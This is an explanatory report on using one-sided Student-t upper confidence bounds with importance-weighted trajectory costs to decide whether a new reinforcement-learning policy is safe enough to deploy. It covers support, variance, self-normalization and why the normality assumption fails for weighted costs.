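# One-sided Student-t confidence bounds for off-policy safety evaluation

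## The decision: is a policy safe enough to run before anyone has run it?

Off-policy safety evaluation estimates how much harm a new decision rule would do, using records from a different rule. The problem arises when software makes a sequence of choices that could injure someone or break something, as in dosing a drug or steering a vehicle. One way to do this is to use the records to compute a one-sided Student-t confidence bound, an upper limit on the average harm. The operator runs the new rule only if that limit is low enough.

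The t distribution is more than a century old and comes from the statistics of small samples. The rest of the method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices through trial and feedback.

### A pole on a cart

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) uses a version of the cart-pole, a standard control exercise. A pole stands on a cart that rolls along a frictionless track with a left and a right limit, and an obstacle hangs over the path to a target area. The task has five requirements: the cart should reach the target in bounded time, the cart must never leave the track's limits, the pole must never fall, the pole must never hit the obstacle, and, for comfort, the pole should stay close to upright as often as possible. An upright pole is too tall to pass under the obstacle,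 so a controller too cautious to let the pole tip would fail the task. The controller has to tip the pole, roll the cart under the obstacle, and recover before the pole falls.

At each time step, the *state* is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *action* is the force on the cart. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s, or the probability density if the force is continuous. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the ordered record of its states, actions and costs. Because the actions are drawn at random, the same policy produces a different trajectory each time.

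Berducci and Grosu keep the *cost* as plain as possible. Entering a state that violates a safety requirement costs 1, every other step costs 0, and a violation ends the episode. The user only has to be able to recognize a violation. A trajectory's total cost is the sum of its step costs, with later steps discounted by a factor β between 0 and 1:

total cost = C₀ + βC₁ + β²C₂ + …

The *expected cost* of a policy is the average of this total over all the trajectories it might produce. It equals the probability that an episode ends in a violation when β = 1, and is smaller when β is below 1 because late failures count for less. For example, if β = 0.99 and every failure happens at step 100, each failure has a discounted cost of about 0.37, so a limit of 0.05 on expected cost would allow a failure rate of nearly 14%.

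Together, these pieces form a *constrained Markov decision process*. "Markov" means the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. "Constrained" means the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most a threshold d. In the cart-pole, the reward is 1 for each safe step into the target area, and each of the three safety requirements can have its own cost and threshold. In their experiments on safe learning, Berducci and Grosu replace the obstacle task with a simpler one, in which the cart stays near a goal position and keeps the pole balanced for 200 steps.

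### Why the new policy cannot simply be tried

The simplest way to estimate a policy's expected cost is to run it a few thousand times and count the failures. Statistical model checking, a family of methods that Berducci and Grosu contrast with their own, does roughly this. The failures are harmless in a simulator but real on a physical machine. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lists applications held back by this sort of worry, including patient diagnosis, the control of neural prostheses and the automatic administration of the anesthetic propofol. The paper itself studies a lower-stakes problem, choosing advertisements for a large company's website, where a bad policy costs money.

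A simulator can show whether a policy is safe only if it models the environment accurately, and in off-policy evaluation the environment's true dynamics are generally unknown. One of Berducci and Grosu's two algorithms learns a model of the dynamics and trains on its predictions, but the final safety check still uses trajectories from the real environment. Similarity to a policy with a good record is not enough to establish safety either. Berducci and Grosu warn that a slight change in a policy's parameters can have unexpected consequences for its performance.

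The operator usually has trajectories from the policy that has been in charge so far, which this report calls the *logging policy*. The policy awaiting judgment is the *new policy*. (Many papers call the first the "behavior policy" and the second the "evaluation policy" or "target policy".) Evaluation is *off-policy* when the data come from a policy other than the one being judged. The old trajectories still provide information about the new policy, provided the logging policy sometimes took the actions that the new one would take. Each trajectory is weighted in the average by its *importance weight*, the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the logging policy, so trajectories that are more likely under the new policy count for more.

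### Why an estimate is not enough

Averaging the reweighted costs gives an estimate of the new policy's expected cost. Under mild conditions the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many datasets would equal the true expected cost. But the operator has only one dataset, and reweighting makes the estimate vary widely from one dataset to the next. In a test on the mountain-car problem, in which a small car must rock its way out of a valley, Thomas and colleagues reweighted 100,000 trajectories whose ordinary scores all lay between 0 and 1. The reweighted scores averaged 0.191, but the largest was about 316. In a dataset of 1,000 trajectories, that one record would have added about 0.316 to the average. They conclude that an estimate without a stated confidence is not enough to justify deploying a policy.

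Suppose the threshold is 0.05, the new policy's expected cost is 0.06, and estimates are normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation 0.02. An operator who releases the policy whenever the estimate is at or below 0.05 will release this unsafe policy in about 31% of datasets. If its expected cost were just above the threshold, the operator would release it about half the time.

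The remedy is to compare the threshold with an *upper bound* instead. This is a number computed from the data that is meant to be at or above the expected cost with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability of error, which is often 0.05. In the made-up case, a 95% upper bound is about 0.033 above the estimate, so the unsafe policy now passes in under 2% of datasets.

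An unsafe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is above the threshold, can pass only if the bound is at or below the threshold, and therefore below the expected cost. The bound falls below the expected cost with probability at most δ, so an unsafe policy passes with probability at most δ, however unsafe it is.

The probability here refers to the data. The new policy's expected cost is fixed but unknown, while the bound would vary if someone collected the trajectories again. Over many repetitions, the fraction of bounds that fall on the wrong side of the true value is the *miss rate*. A method meets its guarantee if its miss rate is at most δ. The main difficulty with using the Student-t bound is that its miss rate on reweighted costs may exceed δ. δ is also easy to confuse with the threshold d, since both are often small probabilities. With undiscounted 0/1 costs, d = 0.02 and δ = 0.05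 mean that the operator tolerates a policy that fails in 2% of episodes and a 5% chance that the test passes a policy that fails more often than that.

Safety requires only an upper limit on the expected cost, because a cost far lower than the data suggested does no harm. A two-sided 95% interval would use half of its 5% error allowance to guard against that harmless case, so its upper end would lie further from the estimate and more safe policies would fail the test. For example, a policy with an expected cost of 0.03, comfortably below the threshold of 0.05, and the same scatter as before passes the one-sided test in about 26% of datasets. It would pass in about 17% if the operator used the upper end of the two-sided interval. Even the one-sided test rejects many safe policies when the data are noisy. The straightforward remedy is to collect more trajectories, which reduces the scatter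 of the estimate.

### Where the method comes from

The distribution behind the bound is due to William Sealy Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery in Dublin. As Zabell (2008), in *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"*, recounts, brewing experiments came in short series, and the company let Gosset publish only under a pseudonym, "Student". The usual practice at the time was to compute the standard deviation from the sample and then use the normal curve as if that value were exact. With few observations it is far from exact. Student, in *The Probable Error of a Mean*, worked out the correct odds for normally distributed data. For ten observations, the normal curve put the odds at about 7,000 to 1 that the true mean lies below the sample mean plus 1.3 sample standard deviations. The real odds are about 550 to 1. This was already a one-sided upper limit, and the old method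 understated its miss rate by a factor of nearly thirteen. (Ronald Fisher introduced the form of the statistic now called t in 1925.)

Student wrote that his conclusions, which assume normality, were "not strictly applicable" to populations known not to be normal, and added that the departure would probably have to be very extreme to cause serious error. This was a fair guess for the measurements he had in mind, but it is less reassuring for reweighted costs, where one record's value can be hundreds of times larger than any ordinary score.

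Earlier methods for off-policy evaluation of sequential decisions produced estimates without confidence bounds. In 2015, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* supplied a lower bound on the new policy's reward that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It used concentration inequalities rather than Student's t distribution. These inequalities hold for any distribution within stated limits, so they tend to give loose bounds. Later that year, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) offered the t test as one of three ways to compute the lower bound in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. They called an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption, such as that the sample mean is exactly normally distributed.

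Researchers then turned from bounding reward to bounding harm. Thomas's 2015 doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, already had a section on high-confidence upper bounds. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) let the user define a measure of undesirable behavior, separate from the algorithm's objective, and limited the probability that the algorithm returns a solution that exceeds zero on that measure. The version published in *Science*, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019), explains that earlier methods could guard only against a fall in the primary objective, where harm doesn't always show up. Its example is a policy that sets insulin doses before meals for a person with type 1 diabetes, with the prevalence of low blood sugar as the thing to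 limit. In simulations, a standard algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar in its objective still often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common.

Berducci and Grosu's cart-pole belongs to this later line, with a cost, a threshold and a t-based upper bound. Formally, switching from reward to cost only changes the sign, since a lower bound on a quantity gives an upper bound on its negative. But in practice, reweighted scores tend to have a long right tail, which affects the two bounds differently. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues expected this tail to make the t-based lower bound on reward overly conservative, which is a safe error. Reweighted costs have the same kind of tail, but the bound is now above the estimate, so the error tends toward releasing policies that should have been refused.

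### The steps in order

The procedure has changed little since 2015. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial on the 2019 framework, presents the procedure in its upper-bound form, and Berducci and Grosu apply the same scheme to policies.

1. Split the logging policy's trajectories into a training set and a held-out set. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* a fifth of the trajectories went to training and the rest to the test.
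2. Use the training set to choose one *candidate policy*. Any learning method will do, as long as it never touches the held-out set.
3. For each held-out trajectory, multiply its total cost by its importance weight. The product is one estimate of the candidate's expected cost.
4. Compute the upper bound at level δ from these products. It is their average plus a margin that grows with their spread and shrinks as their number rises.
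5. Compare the bound with the threshold, which may be a fixed limit or an estimate of the current policy's own expected cost. With k separate costs, compute each bound at level δ/k and require all of them to pass.
6. Release the candidate if the bound is at or below the threshold. Otherwise refuse it.

Steps 3 to 6 make up the *safety test*. The error guarantee depends on the split in step 1, so the split is needed even when data are scarce. Suppose an analyst tested two unsafe policies on all the data and released whichever one passed. Each could pass with probability up to δ, so the probability that at least one passes could be as high as 2δ. With twenty unsafe policies and δ = 0.05, this upper limit reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. A search may consider thousands of policies. Searching only on the training set and testing a single candidate on fresh data keeps the probability of releasing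 an unsafe policy at or below δ.

When the UMass Amherst algorithm refuses a candidate policy, it returns the message "No Solution Found", while Berducci and Grosu's algorithms keep the old policy. A refusal is weak evidence against the candidate, because a small dataset can cause one. In the cart-pole experiments, Berducci and Grosu's algorithm made no updates while data were scarce, because it could not establish an improvement with the required confidence.

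## Turning recorded trajectories into cost estimates

The safety test uses one number per held-out trajectory, the total cost times the importance weight. This reweighting is called *importance sampling*, and it came to reinforcement learning from statistics. *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) traces its single-decision form back at least to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) extended it to sequences of decisions.

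### The importance-weighted cost

Write π_log(a | s) for the probability that the logging policy takes action a in state s, and π_new(a | s) for the same probability under the new policy. A trajectory τ of T steps has the importance weight

w = [π_new(a₀ | s₀) / π_log(a₀ | s₀)] × [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_log(a₁ | s₁)] × … (T factors)

If G is the trajectory's total discounted cost, C₀ + βC₁ + β²C₂ + …, then its importance-weighted cost is

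X = w × G

For a continuous action, such as the force on the cart, probability densities replace the probabilities.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The logging policy picks each with probability 0.5 at every step, while the new policy picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Each A in the record multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each B multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Ten A's in a row give a weight of 1.6¹⁰, about 110, and ten B's give about 0.0001. If both trajectories end in a failure with cost 1, the first enters the average as about 110 and the second as almost nothing. The first weight is so large because the new policy would produce ten A's in about 10.7% of episodes, roughly 110 times as often as the logging policy, which does so in about 0.1%.

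### Why the average is correct

The probability of a trajectory under any policy π is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

Pr(τ | π) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The factors written p are the environment's dynamics, which the operator doesn't know. But they are the same whichever policy is acting, so they cancel when we divide the trajectory's probability under the new policy by its probability under the logging policy. Only the action probabilities remain, and their ratio is w. The expected value of X over data from the logging policy is therefore

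E[X] = Σ Pr(τ | π_log) × w × G(τ) = Σ Pr(τ | π_new) × G(τ)

where the sums run over all possible trajectories. The right-hand side is the new policy's expected cost, so X is unbiased. This holds for each trajectory separately, however few there are.

In a one-step version, suppose A causes a failure 10% of the time and B 30% of the time. The logging policy's expected cost is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20, and the new policy's is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. The weighted costs have an expected value of 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, which is also 0.14. The operator can therefore estimate the new policy's expected cost by averaging the weighted costs, without knowing either failure rate.

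### What the data must satisfy

The weight has the logging policy's probabilities in its denominator, so someone must have recorded them or be able to recompute them. Berducci and Grosu store the logarithm of each action's probability with the state, action and cost. Recording the probabilities is easy if the logging policy is a program that draws its actions at random. It is much harder if a doctor chose the actions, because a doctor's choices follow no written probabilities and may depend on information missing from the patient's record. Precup and colleagues require that the logging probabilities be known and depend only on the current state.

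Small errors in these probabilities compound. Suppose the analyst believes that the logging policy takes A with probability 0.55, but the true probability is 0.5. The weight for ten A's falls from 110 to 42. The average weight over all ten-step trajectories, which should be 1, falls to about 0.60. A policy that failed in every episode would therefore appear to fail in only about 60% of them.

When the probabilities are missing, a common workaround is to estimate the logging policy from the data, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) cautions that importance sampling may then be biased, but *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the resulting estimates are sometimes better than the traditional ones. That is a good reason to use them for choosing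 among policies, but a weaker reason to use them in a safety test, where a small bias in the wrong direction can matter more than a reduction in the average error.

The trajectories should also be independent of one another, because the margin that the t bound adds to the average assumes independence. The average is unbiased either way. Steps within an episode are not independent, so each episode counts as one observation, and 1,000 episodes of 200 steps give 1,000 observations, not 200,000. Episodes are independent if each one starts afresh and nothing carries over between them. Wear on the cart's bearings or a patient who appears twice would make them dependent. The episodes can come from different logging policies. Thomas and colleagues label each trajectory with the policy that generated it and divide by that policy's probabilities, so each X has the right mean, though some will vary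 more than others.

The environment must also be *stationary*, meaning that its dynamics don't change between recording and deployment. Otherwise the factors p in the numerator describe the future and those in the denominator describe the past, so they no longer cancel. Agarwal and Kakade describe the estimate as answering the counterfactual question of what would have happened if the new policy had been running when the data were collected. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues concede that their guarantees are only approximate when this assumption fails. They mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies daily for this reason.

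### Actions that the logging policy never took

The remaining requirement is *support*. Wherever the new policy might take an action, the logging policy must have some chance of taking it too.

Suppose the logging policy in the one-step example always takes A, while the new policy still takes B a fifth of the time. Every record now has a weight of 0.8/1 = 0.8, and A fails 10% of the time, so the weighted costs average 0.08. The true expected cost is 0.14. The estimate omits B's contribution of 0.06 because B never appears in the data. If B failed every time, the true cost would be 0.28 and the estimate would still be 0.08. With a threshold of 0.10, the new policy should fail the test, but collecting more data would only make it more likely to pass.

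In general, the sum in the proof covers only the trajectories that the logging policy can produce. So

E[X] = expected cost − Σ Pr(τ | π_new) × G(τ)

where this sum runs over the trajectories that the new policy can produce and the logging policy cannot. Costs are never negative, so missing support can only push the estimate down. Thomas and colleagues prove the same result for rewards, where it does no harm to their guarantee, because a lower bound on something smaller than the true reward is also a lower bound on the true reward. For an upper bound on cost, the error is in the dangerous direction, and the confidence level 1 − δ makes no allowance for it. The problem is likely to be worst where safety matters most, since engineers who design a cautious logging policy will tend to leave out the actions they think are dangerous.

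If the total cost has a known maximum, say 1, the operator can reverse the direction of the error by applying the weights to 1 − G instead of G and subtracting the average from 1. In effect, this treats every trajectory without support as a certain failure. In the example it gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, the expected cost if B always fails. The reversed estimate is usually noisier. When failures are rare, most trajectories have G = 0, so they add nothing to the ordinary average but add their full weight to the reversed one.

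No estimator can fill this gap from the data alone. Agarwal and Kakade note that if two policies systematically disagree in a fraction ε of situations, a bias of order ε is in general unavoidable. They suggest that if the new policy is known when data collection begins, the operator can follow it perhaps half the time. This would work for advertisements, but in a safety problem it means running the untested policy on real patients or machines. A more cautious operator might have the logging policy take B 1% of the time. That restores support, but each B in the record then multiplies the weight by 0.2/0.01 = 20.

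### How widely the weights vary

Under the fair-coin logging policy, which has full support, the weight of a ten-step trajectory depends only on how many of its actions were A.

| Number of A's in ten steps | Share of logged trajectories | Weight | Share of the expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 62.3% | 0.11 or less | 3.3% |
| 6 | 20.5% | 0.43 | 8.8% |
| 7 | 11.7% | 1.7 | 20.1% |
| 8 | 4.4% | 6.9 | 30.2% |
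| 9 | 1.0% | 27.5 | 26.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 110 | 10.7% |

The expected weight is 1, but more than 80% of trajectories have a weight below 1. Trajectories with eight or more A's make up about 5.5% of the data but contribute 68% of the expected weight.

The mean squared weight measures this spread. For one step it is 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36. Neither policy depends on the state in this example, so the steps are independent and their mean squared weights multiply. The product is 1.36¹⁰, or about 21.6, over 10 steps and about 4.75 million over 50.

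Suppose that 5% of episodes end in a failure with a cost of 1, whatever actions the policy takes. If we ran the new policy directly, each episode's cost would have a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Over ten steps, the importance-weighted cost has a variance of about 1.08, which is 23 times larger, so 1,000 logged trajectories give an estimate about as precise as 44 direct runs would. Over 50 steps, the variance is about 5 million times larger than with direct runs, and no realistic dataset would be enough.

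The variance depends heavily on how much the two policies differ. If the new policy took A with probability 0.55 instead of 0.8, the mean squared weight would be 1.01 per step and only about 1.64 over 50 steps, so long episodes are manageable when the proposed change is small. Agarwal and Kakade derive the variance for a single decision and find that it generally grows with the square of the weight, even when each action's reward is certain.

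Long trajectories also make it hard to check for missing support. With full support the weights average 1 in expectation, as setting G = 1 in the proof shows, but a sample average well below 1 is not reliable evidence that support is missing. In the 50-step example, more than half of the expected weight comes from trajectories with at least 40 A's, and the logging policy produces one of these about once in 84,000 episodes. A dataset of 1,000 trajectories has about a 1% chance of containing any. Its average weight will usually be far below 1 even with full support, and its estimated cost will usually be too low, which also affects the upper bound computed from it.

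The mountain-car data from *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* show the same pattern in a standard test problem. The trajectories were only 20 steps long, and the new policy was related to the logging policy because Thomas and colleagues had chosen it by moving from the logging policy along the natural policy gradient, a direction in which performance should improve. The largest of the 100,000 weighted returns was about 316, far below the tightest upper limit they could compute for a single weighted return, about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. To get this limit, they found the state and action with the largest probability ratio, which works out at just under 3, and assumed it occurred at all 20 steps of a trajectory with the highest possible return. The bounds they report for the same data imply a limit closer to 1.5 billion.

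It is unclear whether a trajectory anywhere near that limit could occur, and 100,000 records are too few to find out. In the two-action example, the largest possible weight over 20 steps is about 12,000. It occurs about once in a million logged episodes, so about nine in ten datasets of 100,000 episodes would not contain it.

### Weighting each cost separately

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies every cost in a trajectory by the ratios for all of its steps, including steps that came after the cost. This adds noise for no benefit, because the action at step nine cannot affect a cost at step two. Precup and colleagues proposed *per-decision* weighting, which multiplies each cost only by the ratios up to that point:

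X = w₀C₀ + βw₁C₁ + β²w₂C₂ + …

where w_t is the product of the ratios from step 0 to step t. The estimate is still unbiased, because the later ratios average 1 whatever has happened before them. (In the example, 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.) If the only cost in a ten-step episode comes at the first step, the relevant mean squared weight falls from 21.6 to 1.36.

Per-decision weighting still yields one number per trajectory, with the right mean and independent of the others, so the t bound can use it unchanged. According to *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, its variance is often lower than that of ordinary weighting. Per-decision weighting makes no difference in Berducci and Grosu's cart-pole, because the only cost comes at the last step and there are no later ratios to drop. It is more useful when costs build up along the way, as with repeated episodes of low blood sugar over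 a month.

Precup and colleagues compared several estimators on 100 randomly generated decision problems, each with 100 states and two actions. The new policy took the first action 80% of the time, as in the example here. Per-decision weighting was relatively efficient in the long run when the logging policy chose each action half the time, but relatively slow when the logging policy took the first action only 20% of the time. With the second logging policy, the ratios are 4 and 0.25, and the mean squared weight per step rises from 1.36 to 3.25. Ordinary importance sampling was generally slow and had high variance.

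### Dividing by the total weight

In the same experiment, a different modification did much better than ordinary importance sampling. *Self-normalized* weighting, which most papers call weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

estimate = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here the subscripts number the trajectories. A huge weight now appears in the denominator as well as the numerator, which limits its effect on the estimate. The estimate is a weighted average of the observed costs, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For example, a failure with a weight of 110 can raise the estimated failure rate to at most 1.

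The self-normalized estimate, however, is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that trajectory's cost. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) explains that this is an unbiased estimate of the logging policy's expected cost. As the number of trajectories grows, the estimate moves toward the new policy's expected cost. In the one-step example, where the expected cost is 0.20 under the logging policy and 0.14 under the new policy, the self-normalized estimate averages 0.20 with one trajectory, 0.17 with two and about 0.158 with three.

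The bias is conservative here because the logging policy is more dangerous than the new one. If the new policy took B 80% of the time, its expected cost would be 0.26, and the estimate would start at 0.20 and approach the true value from below. The bias therefore makes a new policy look too safe when it is more dangerous than the logging policy, which is the case the safety test is meant to detect.

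Self-normalized weighting also violates the t bound's assumptions. The bound takes n independent numbers, each with the expected cost as its mean, and uses their scatter to set the margin. Self-normalization divides each trajectory's contribution by the sum of all the trajectories' weights, so the contributions are no longer independent, and none is an unbiased estimate of the expected cost. The analyst has only one estimate for the whole dataset and must assess its uncertainty another way, such as by recomputing it on many resampled copies of the data.

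Thomas and colleagues use both kinds of weighting in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. They rank candidate policies by the self-normalized estimate, accepting a little bias for lower variance, and use ordinary importance-weighted returns for the safety test.

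## Computing the one-sided Student-t upper bound

Reweighting turns the held-out data into n numbers, X₁ to Xₙ, one importance-weighted cost per trajectory. If the logging policy has full support, the mean of each Xᵢ is the new policy's expected cost. The t bound uses only n, the sample mean and the sample standard deviation from these data.

### The formula

The average is

X̄ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

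and the sample standard deviation is

s = √{ [(X₁ − X̄)² + … + (Xₙ − X̄)²] / (n − 1) }

The upper bound on the expected cost is

U = X̄ + t(1 − δ, n − 1) × s/√n

The quantity s/√n is the *standard error*, an estimate of how much the average would vary from one dataset to the next. The multiplier t(1 − δ, n − 1) is the 1 − δ quantile of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, the value that a variable with this distribution stays below with probability 1 − δ. Printed tables and statistics packages provide it. Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign gives a lower bound, the form stated in Thomas's dissertation.

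The divisor in s is n − 1 because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true expected cost. Dividing by n would give only (n − 1)/n of the true variance, on average. Some software, including Python's NumPy library, divides by n by default, which makes the margin about 2.5% too small with 20 trajectories and about 0.1% too small with 400.

### A worked case

Suppose the threshold and δ are both 0.05, and the weighted costs have a mean of 0.031 and a standard deviation of 0.24. If an episode's cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, running the new policy directly would give a standard deviation of about 0.17. Reweighting has therefore roughly doubled the variance, a mild increase that suggests the two policies are similar.

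| | 400 trajectories | 500 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Average, X̄ | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Standard error, s/√n | 0.0120 | 0.0107 |
| t quantile | 1.649 | 1.648 |
| Margin | 0.0198 | 0.0177 |
| Upper bound, U | 0.0508 | 0.0487 |
| Decision | refuse | release |

The estimated cost is the same in both columns and well below the threshold of 0.05. The operator refuses the policy at 400 trajectories because the upper bound is still slightly above the threshold. With this average and standard deviation, 434 trajectories would be just enough to accept it. The margin between the estimate and the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

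In practice, the average and standard deviation would change as new trajectories came in. If the policy's true expected cost were 0.031, the true standard deviation were 0.24, and the average were normally distributed, the policy would pass in about 47% of datasets of 400 trajectories and 55% of datasets of 500. To give this safe policy a 90% chance of passing, the operator would need about 1,370 trajectories. The operator should do this calculation before collecting the data, because testing again after every new batch gives an unsafe policy extra chances to pass.

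### Why the formula works for normal data

Suppose the X's are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Here μ is the expected cost, the unknown quantity to be bounded. The average X̄ is then normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ/√n, so

Z = (X̄ − μ) / (σ/√n)

has a standard normal distribution. If the operator knew σ, the derivation could stop here. A standard normal variable is at least −1.645 with probability 0.95, so X̄ + 1.645σ/√n would be a 95% upper bound.

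But σ is unknown, and the operator has to use s in its place. The ratio becomes

T = (X̄ − μ) / (s/√n)

which varies more than Z because its denominator also changes from dataset to dataset. To find the distribution of T, we need to know how s behaves and whether it is related to X̄.

A geometric argument answers both questions. We can treat the n numbers as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. If they are independent normal draws with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, the point's probability density depends only on its distance from the center (μ, μ, …, μ), so rotating the axes doesn't change the shape of the distribution. We rotate the first axis onto the diagonal, the direction in which all the X's increase equally. A point's position on this axis depends only on X̄. The other n − 1 coordinates are independent of it and of one another, each is normal with mean 0 and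 standard deviation σ, and their squares add up to (n − 1)s².

So X̄ and s are independent, and (n − 1)s²/σ² is a sum of n − 1 squared standard normal variables. Statisticians call the distribution of this sum chi-squared with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Dividing the top and bottom of T by σ/√n gives

T = Z / (s/σ)

in which a standard normal variable is divided by the square root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom. This is the definition of the t distribution. Its density at a value x is proportional to

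(1 + x²/(n − 1))^(−n/2)

Neither μ nor σ appears in this expression, so one table works for every normal population.

Student reached the same, correct curve, but his proof was incomplete. He calculated the first four moments of s², noticed that they matched a known family of curves, and assumed that the match was exact, admitting that he had no proof. He also showed only that s² is uncorrelated with the squared distance of the average from μ, which is weaker than independence. He tabulated the ratio z = (X̄ − μ)/s, using divisor n in s², so the modern T equals z√(n − 1).

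The bound now takes only a rearrangement. The t distribution is symmetric around zero, so with probability 1 − δ

(X̄ − μ) / (s/√n) ≥ −t(1 − δ, n − 1)

Multiplying both sides by s/√n and moving the terms around gives

μ ≤ X̄ + t(1 − δ, n − 1) × s/√n

The right-hand side is U, so for normal data U falls below the expected cost with probability exactly δ for any n ≥ 2. This happens when the average is too low and s is too small to make up the difference. With normal data, a low average does not make a small s more likely, but this is special to the normal distribution and fails when costs are skewed.

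### The bound as a hypothesis test

Berducci and Grosu say they obtain their bound with a one-sided t test. Here, the test and the bound always give the same decision.

The test starts from the hypothesis that the policy is unsafe, with an expected cost at or above the threshold d. It rejects this hypothesis if the average lies far enough below d, measured in standard errors:

(X̄ − d) / (s/√n) ≤ −t(1 − δ, n − 1)

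Multiplying by s/√n and rearranging gives X̄ + t(1 − δ, n − 1) × s/√n ≤ d, which is U ≤ d. So the test rejects the hypothesis that the policy is unsafe exactly when the upper bound U is at or below the threshold d.

With 400 trajectories, the left-hand side in the worked case is −0.019/0.0120 = −1.58, which is above −1.649. With 500, it is −1.77, which is below −1.648. The corresponding *p-values*, the smallest δ at which each dataset would pass, are about 0.057 and 0.039.

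The operator starts from the hypothesis that the policy is unsafe and accepts it only if the data contradict this, so a small dataset leads to refusal. If the operator instead assumed the policy was safe and refused it only if the data contradicted that, they would accept almost any policy when the dataset was small.

The code on the *Safety Test* page of UMass Amherst's tutorial uses another equivalent form, which defines each safety requirement as a quantity g that should be at most zero. For a cost with threshold d, g is the expected cost minus d. Subtracting 0.05 from every weighted cost lowers the average to −0.019 and leaves s unchanged, so the bounds become 0.0008 and −0.0013. The code fails a candidate only if the bound is greater than zero, so a bound exactly at the threshold passes.

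Computing a bound doesn't require the threshold d, which is a practical advantage over a bare test result. An unsafe policy therefore has at most a δ chance of passing, whatever d is and whenever the operator chose it. This holds even if d is itself an estimate, as when Berducci and Grosu set it to the estimated cost of the current policy, but the guarantee is then relative to that estimate. If the estimate is too high, the new policy can pass and still be more dangerous than the current one. Their correctness theorem claims that the new policy's true cost is at most the current policy's true cost with probability at least 1 − δ, but the proof doesn't account for error in the estimate of the current policy's cost.

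### Why the bound is never exact for weighted costs

Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, describes the t interval as exact for independent draws from one normal distribution and approximate otherwise. Papers on safe reinforcement learning often state a condition that looks weaker. Thomas assumes only that the average is normally distributed and calls this assumption false but often reasonable. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use the bound to check language models for harmful responses and say that it is exact only if the sum of the samples is normally distributed.

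However, requiring the average of independent weighted costs to be exactly normal is no weaker than requiring each weighted cost to be normal. Harald Cramér proved Paul Lévy's conjecture that if a sum of independent random variables is normal, then each variable is normal. The same applies to the average, which is the sum divided by n.

A weighted cost can't be normally distributed, because importance weights and costs are never negative, while a normal distribution gives some probability to every interval of negative numbers. Thomas notes that an average can be exactly normal only if at least some of its terms are unbounded. Even unbounded weighted costs would fail, because by Cramér's theorem an average of independent terms is exactly normal only if every term is normal. The assumption behind the exact guarantee is therefore false for every dataset of this kind, whatever its size. More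 data can only bring the distribution of the average closer to normal, through the central limit theorem.

When failures are rare, the bound can fall below the true expected cost more often than the nominal δ. Suppose that 1% of episodes fail at a cost of 1 and that the new policy is the same as the logging policy, so every weight is 1. A dataset of 200 trajectories contains no failures about 13% of the time. Every X is then 0, and so are the average, s and the bound. Owen also lets the interval shrink to a single point when all the values are equal. The true expected cost is 0.01, so the miss rate is at least 13% with a nominal δ of 5%. A policy with this cost would pass at any threshold, however strict, whenever the dataset contained no failures.

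The t distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution only because it accounts for estimating σ from normal data. It does not account for the heavy tail of weighted costs. The next table shows how large the correction for estimating σ is at δ = 0.05, and how often the bound would miss with normal data if the operator used the normal quantile of 1.645 instead.

| Trajectories | t quantile | Miss rate with 1.645 instead |
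|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.132 | 8.8% |
| 20 | 1.729 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1.677 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 1.660 | 5.2% |
| 400 | 1.649 | 5.0% |

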